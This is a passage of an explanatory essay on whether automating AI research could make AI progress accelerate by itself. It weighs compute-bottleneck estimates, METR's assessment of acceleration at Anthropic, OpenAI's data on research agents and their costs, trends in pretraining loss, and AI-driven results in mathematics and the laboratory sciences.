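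But the companies may have bought all that compute because useful experiments were getting bigger. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model takes 1,000 times as much compute to train. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that model's size then costs 100 times as much. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

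The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. The biggest gap is in research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

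In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion requires φ above 1. Even a fixed team of human researchers could then make progress accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is above 1, it is enough for φ and λ to add up to more than 1. With λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues' figure for computer chips would meet that condition, but their figure for the whole economy would fall far short.

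### Whether compute sets a hard limit

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who has written several studies of automated AI research, argues against a hard limit. Davidson was responding to the research organisation Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, equivalent to a θ of about −0.4 in the bottleneck formula. The next table shows what different values of θ would mean if thinking and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

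| θ | Progress with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. The studies behind such estimates compare situations where the number of workers per machine differs by perhaps a factor of two, while AI could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers cited by Davidson guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. That is only a guess, but it exceeds 5.7, the largest speedup possible with a θ of −0.4, however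 much thinking is added.

Better thinking can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, they can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. They can also stop failing experiments early, or learn from smaller ones. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. A company needs only one route to better AI that uses little compute, so a bottleneck would have to block every such route to stop progress.

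From all this, Davidson puts θ between −0.2 and 0 and expects compute to seriously limit progress only in the later stages of an explosion. The table suggests that the difference between these two values would show somewhat sooner, since with a thousandfold increase in thinking, progress is already three times as fast with a θ of 0 as with −0.2. Davidson rules out lower values mainly because a limit below ten times seems implausible, a judgement based on talking to AI researchers. The post gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

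The most serious reply underlies Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. If researchers learn much only from experiments close to the size of the largest models, more efficient algorithms don't help, because the largest models become more capable too. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is fair evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the companies were also hiring quickly and the extra staff may have made up for having fewer experiments.

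*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites research finding that improvements in algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Many of these improvements therefore help mainly when compute is growing. But researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because their employers were building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for other kinds of improvements.

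A reader of Davidson's post raised a different objection to any strongly negative θ. For a company with today's compute and a single slow researcher, the same formula could be used to argue that adding billions of brilliant colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold, which is plainly wrong. But the table assumes that neither input is much scarcer than the other at the start, and in that company thinking would be far scarcer than compute. The ceiling therefore depends on a company's initial balance of thinking and compute. AI companies pay very high salaries and also buy all the compute they can, so neither input looks plentiful today.

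### When progress would sustain itself

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to work out from data on AI itself whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips or people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its calculation has three steps:

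1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort seems to bring about 1% more efficiency.
2. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. Each point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15% to pay for the next one.

Between February 2025 and the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points. Anthropic's engineers then reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. According to the paper, even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On these numbers, the feedback was not yet strong enough, although it was getting stronger.

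In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone forces a company to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Acceleration lasts only if the return on research is above 1 for both kinds of improvement. This return compares the growth of each kind with what it takes to keep up the pace.

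Tadepalli's best estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs to reflect their uncertainty, both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck would stop the process first.

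The capability figure is based on the length of benchmark tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and in the model each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam objects that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. He points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. If he is right, the true return on capability may be much lower than 3.45.

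Several of the most important quantities are still unmeasured, at least in public. Estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on what share of their research budgets companies spend running AI agents. It suggests measuring how easily thinking replaces experiments by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option it proposes is to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey may not tell us much, because a formula with a ceiling and one without predict similar results for a doubling.

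### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

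*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

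METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. But training compute is only part of the compute a company uses. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that brings AI's share below 50%.

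One formula he uses makes software progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress becomes twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone 1.37 times. To double the speed of progress through labour alone, the company would need 3.5 times as much labour. Splitting the credit between the two is somewhat artificial here, because better AI made the extra compute worth buying and would have achieved less without it.

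Employees' own impressions are much more dramatic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. If researchers really had become 12 times as productive while compute stayed fixed, the formula above would make progress 3.9 times as fast. A harmonic average with the same weights gives

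1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ 12 + 0.45) ≈ 2.0

which is close to what METR measured. This looks like support for the strong bottlenecks in Benjamin Jones's model, but people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true gain was 3.5 times, the formula without a ceiling fits just as well.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic is also still adding chips, so we can infer little from the finding about how fast the company could improve its models with only the chips it has now.

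### What OpenAI's agents can do and what they cost

OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic allowed METR to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the change may come from researchers giving agents different tasks as the agents improved. The next table combines figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

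| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

People do all of this work at a computer, so a lack of laboratories can't explain the low figures at the bottom. The agents aren't good enough at some kinds of thinking yet. OpenAI's researchers also believed they were still better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, and most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models came from people. Good research judgement is still scarce at OpenAI, even though routine thinking has become abundant.

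AI thinking still costs money. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. At the October rate, 250 working days would come to $600,000. The heaviest tenth of users each used about $23,000 worth a day or more. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. It didn't publish the starting share, so we can't tell whether agents are taking compute away from experiments.

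OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers, which iXBT reports, were 40% of their team's people or 30% of its compute. These answers allow a rough estimate of what each input is worth. If losing 40% of the people hurts as much as losing 30% of the compute, then in a formula like Tadepalli's the exponents would be about 0.41 for people and 0.59 for compute. Either loss would slow the team by about 19%:

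0.6^0.41 ≈ 0.7^0.59 ≈ 0.81

By this estimate, the agents make a team about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the doubling at Anthropic. The estimate treats two separate median answers as if one typical person had given both, and it assumes θ is 0. Staff may also have imagined losing their weakest colleagues first, which would make the loss smaller still.

OpenAI's results are similar. The work agents did each day per researcher rose 11-fold, from half a working day's worth to 5.7 days' worth. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. The OpenAI figure covers many months before agents did most of this work, so the current pace could be faster. OpenAI itself warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that bottlenecks would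 probably keep overall progress from matching the growth in code and experiments.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November OpenAI also released a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

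The comparison makes the recent period look better than it should. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. There is also little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

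Even if the acceleration is real, we can't tell from loss alone what caused it. Loss falls when a company trains a model with more compute or when researchers find a better method. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, each further reduction should take more compute than the last, so a sudden acceleration suggests methods have improved, unless OpenAI also greatly increased its compute. To separate the two causes, we would need OpenAI to publish the training compute behind each model, or to retrain an old model with new methods and the original amount of compute.

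### Mathematics and the laboratory sciences

If material needs limit progress, AI should speed up mathematics most, AI research less, and laboratory sciences least. Mathematics fits this prediction so far. The Navier–Stokes solution took OpenAI's models 88 hours and about 10,000 agents, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer-checkable version followed the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of the company's agents wrote the first complete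 computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

This fits Mukunda's point about quick feedback, since a program can check each step of a formal proof and thousands of agents can discard bad approaches at once. But we rarely hear about the problems on which agents made no progress. People may also have supplied some of the thinking. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI says it never saw that work.

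AI research lies in between. Its experiments run on computers, and OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents had cut the time needed to test some experimental tools from several days to one. But a large training run still occupies many chips until it finishes, however quickly someone thought of it.

Drug discovery has no measurement comparable to METR's, and could hardly have one yet, because development usually takes 10 to 15 years. A drug that agents helped design in 2026 would probably reach patients in the late 2030s. AI has sped up individual steps such as antibody design, but nobody knows how many of the 35,000 designs from Anthropic's partnerships will work. As with AlphaFold, faster design shortens only part of a project. Better designs could help more by reducing failures in trials, but only the trials will show whether they do. In materials science, too, people still have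 to make and test what programs like GNoME propose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts similarly uneven progress, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

We would expect the contrast between mathematics and medicine if thinking and equipment are complements. But it is weak evidence, because a field where any result takes ten years would look slow in 2026 even if AI had already transformed it.

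Mathematics also shows that people still have to choose how to use resources when thinking is cheap. The median spending and the amount of agent work at OpenAI in October imply that eight hours of an agent's work cost very roughly $420 ($2,400 ÷ 5.7). At that price, 880,000 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem would cost about $46 million, as much as 55 average NIH grants in 2025. The true cost could be several times higher or lower, since the calculation divides a median by what is probably an average, and some agents may have been idle part of the time. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks and argued that the real aim of mathematics is understanding, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026). OpenAI could have used the same chips to serve customers,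 test new training methods or work on mathematics that the medallists considered more valuable.
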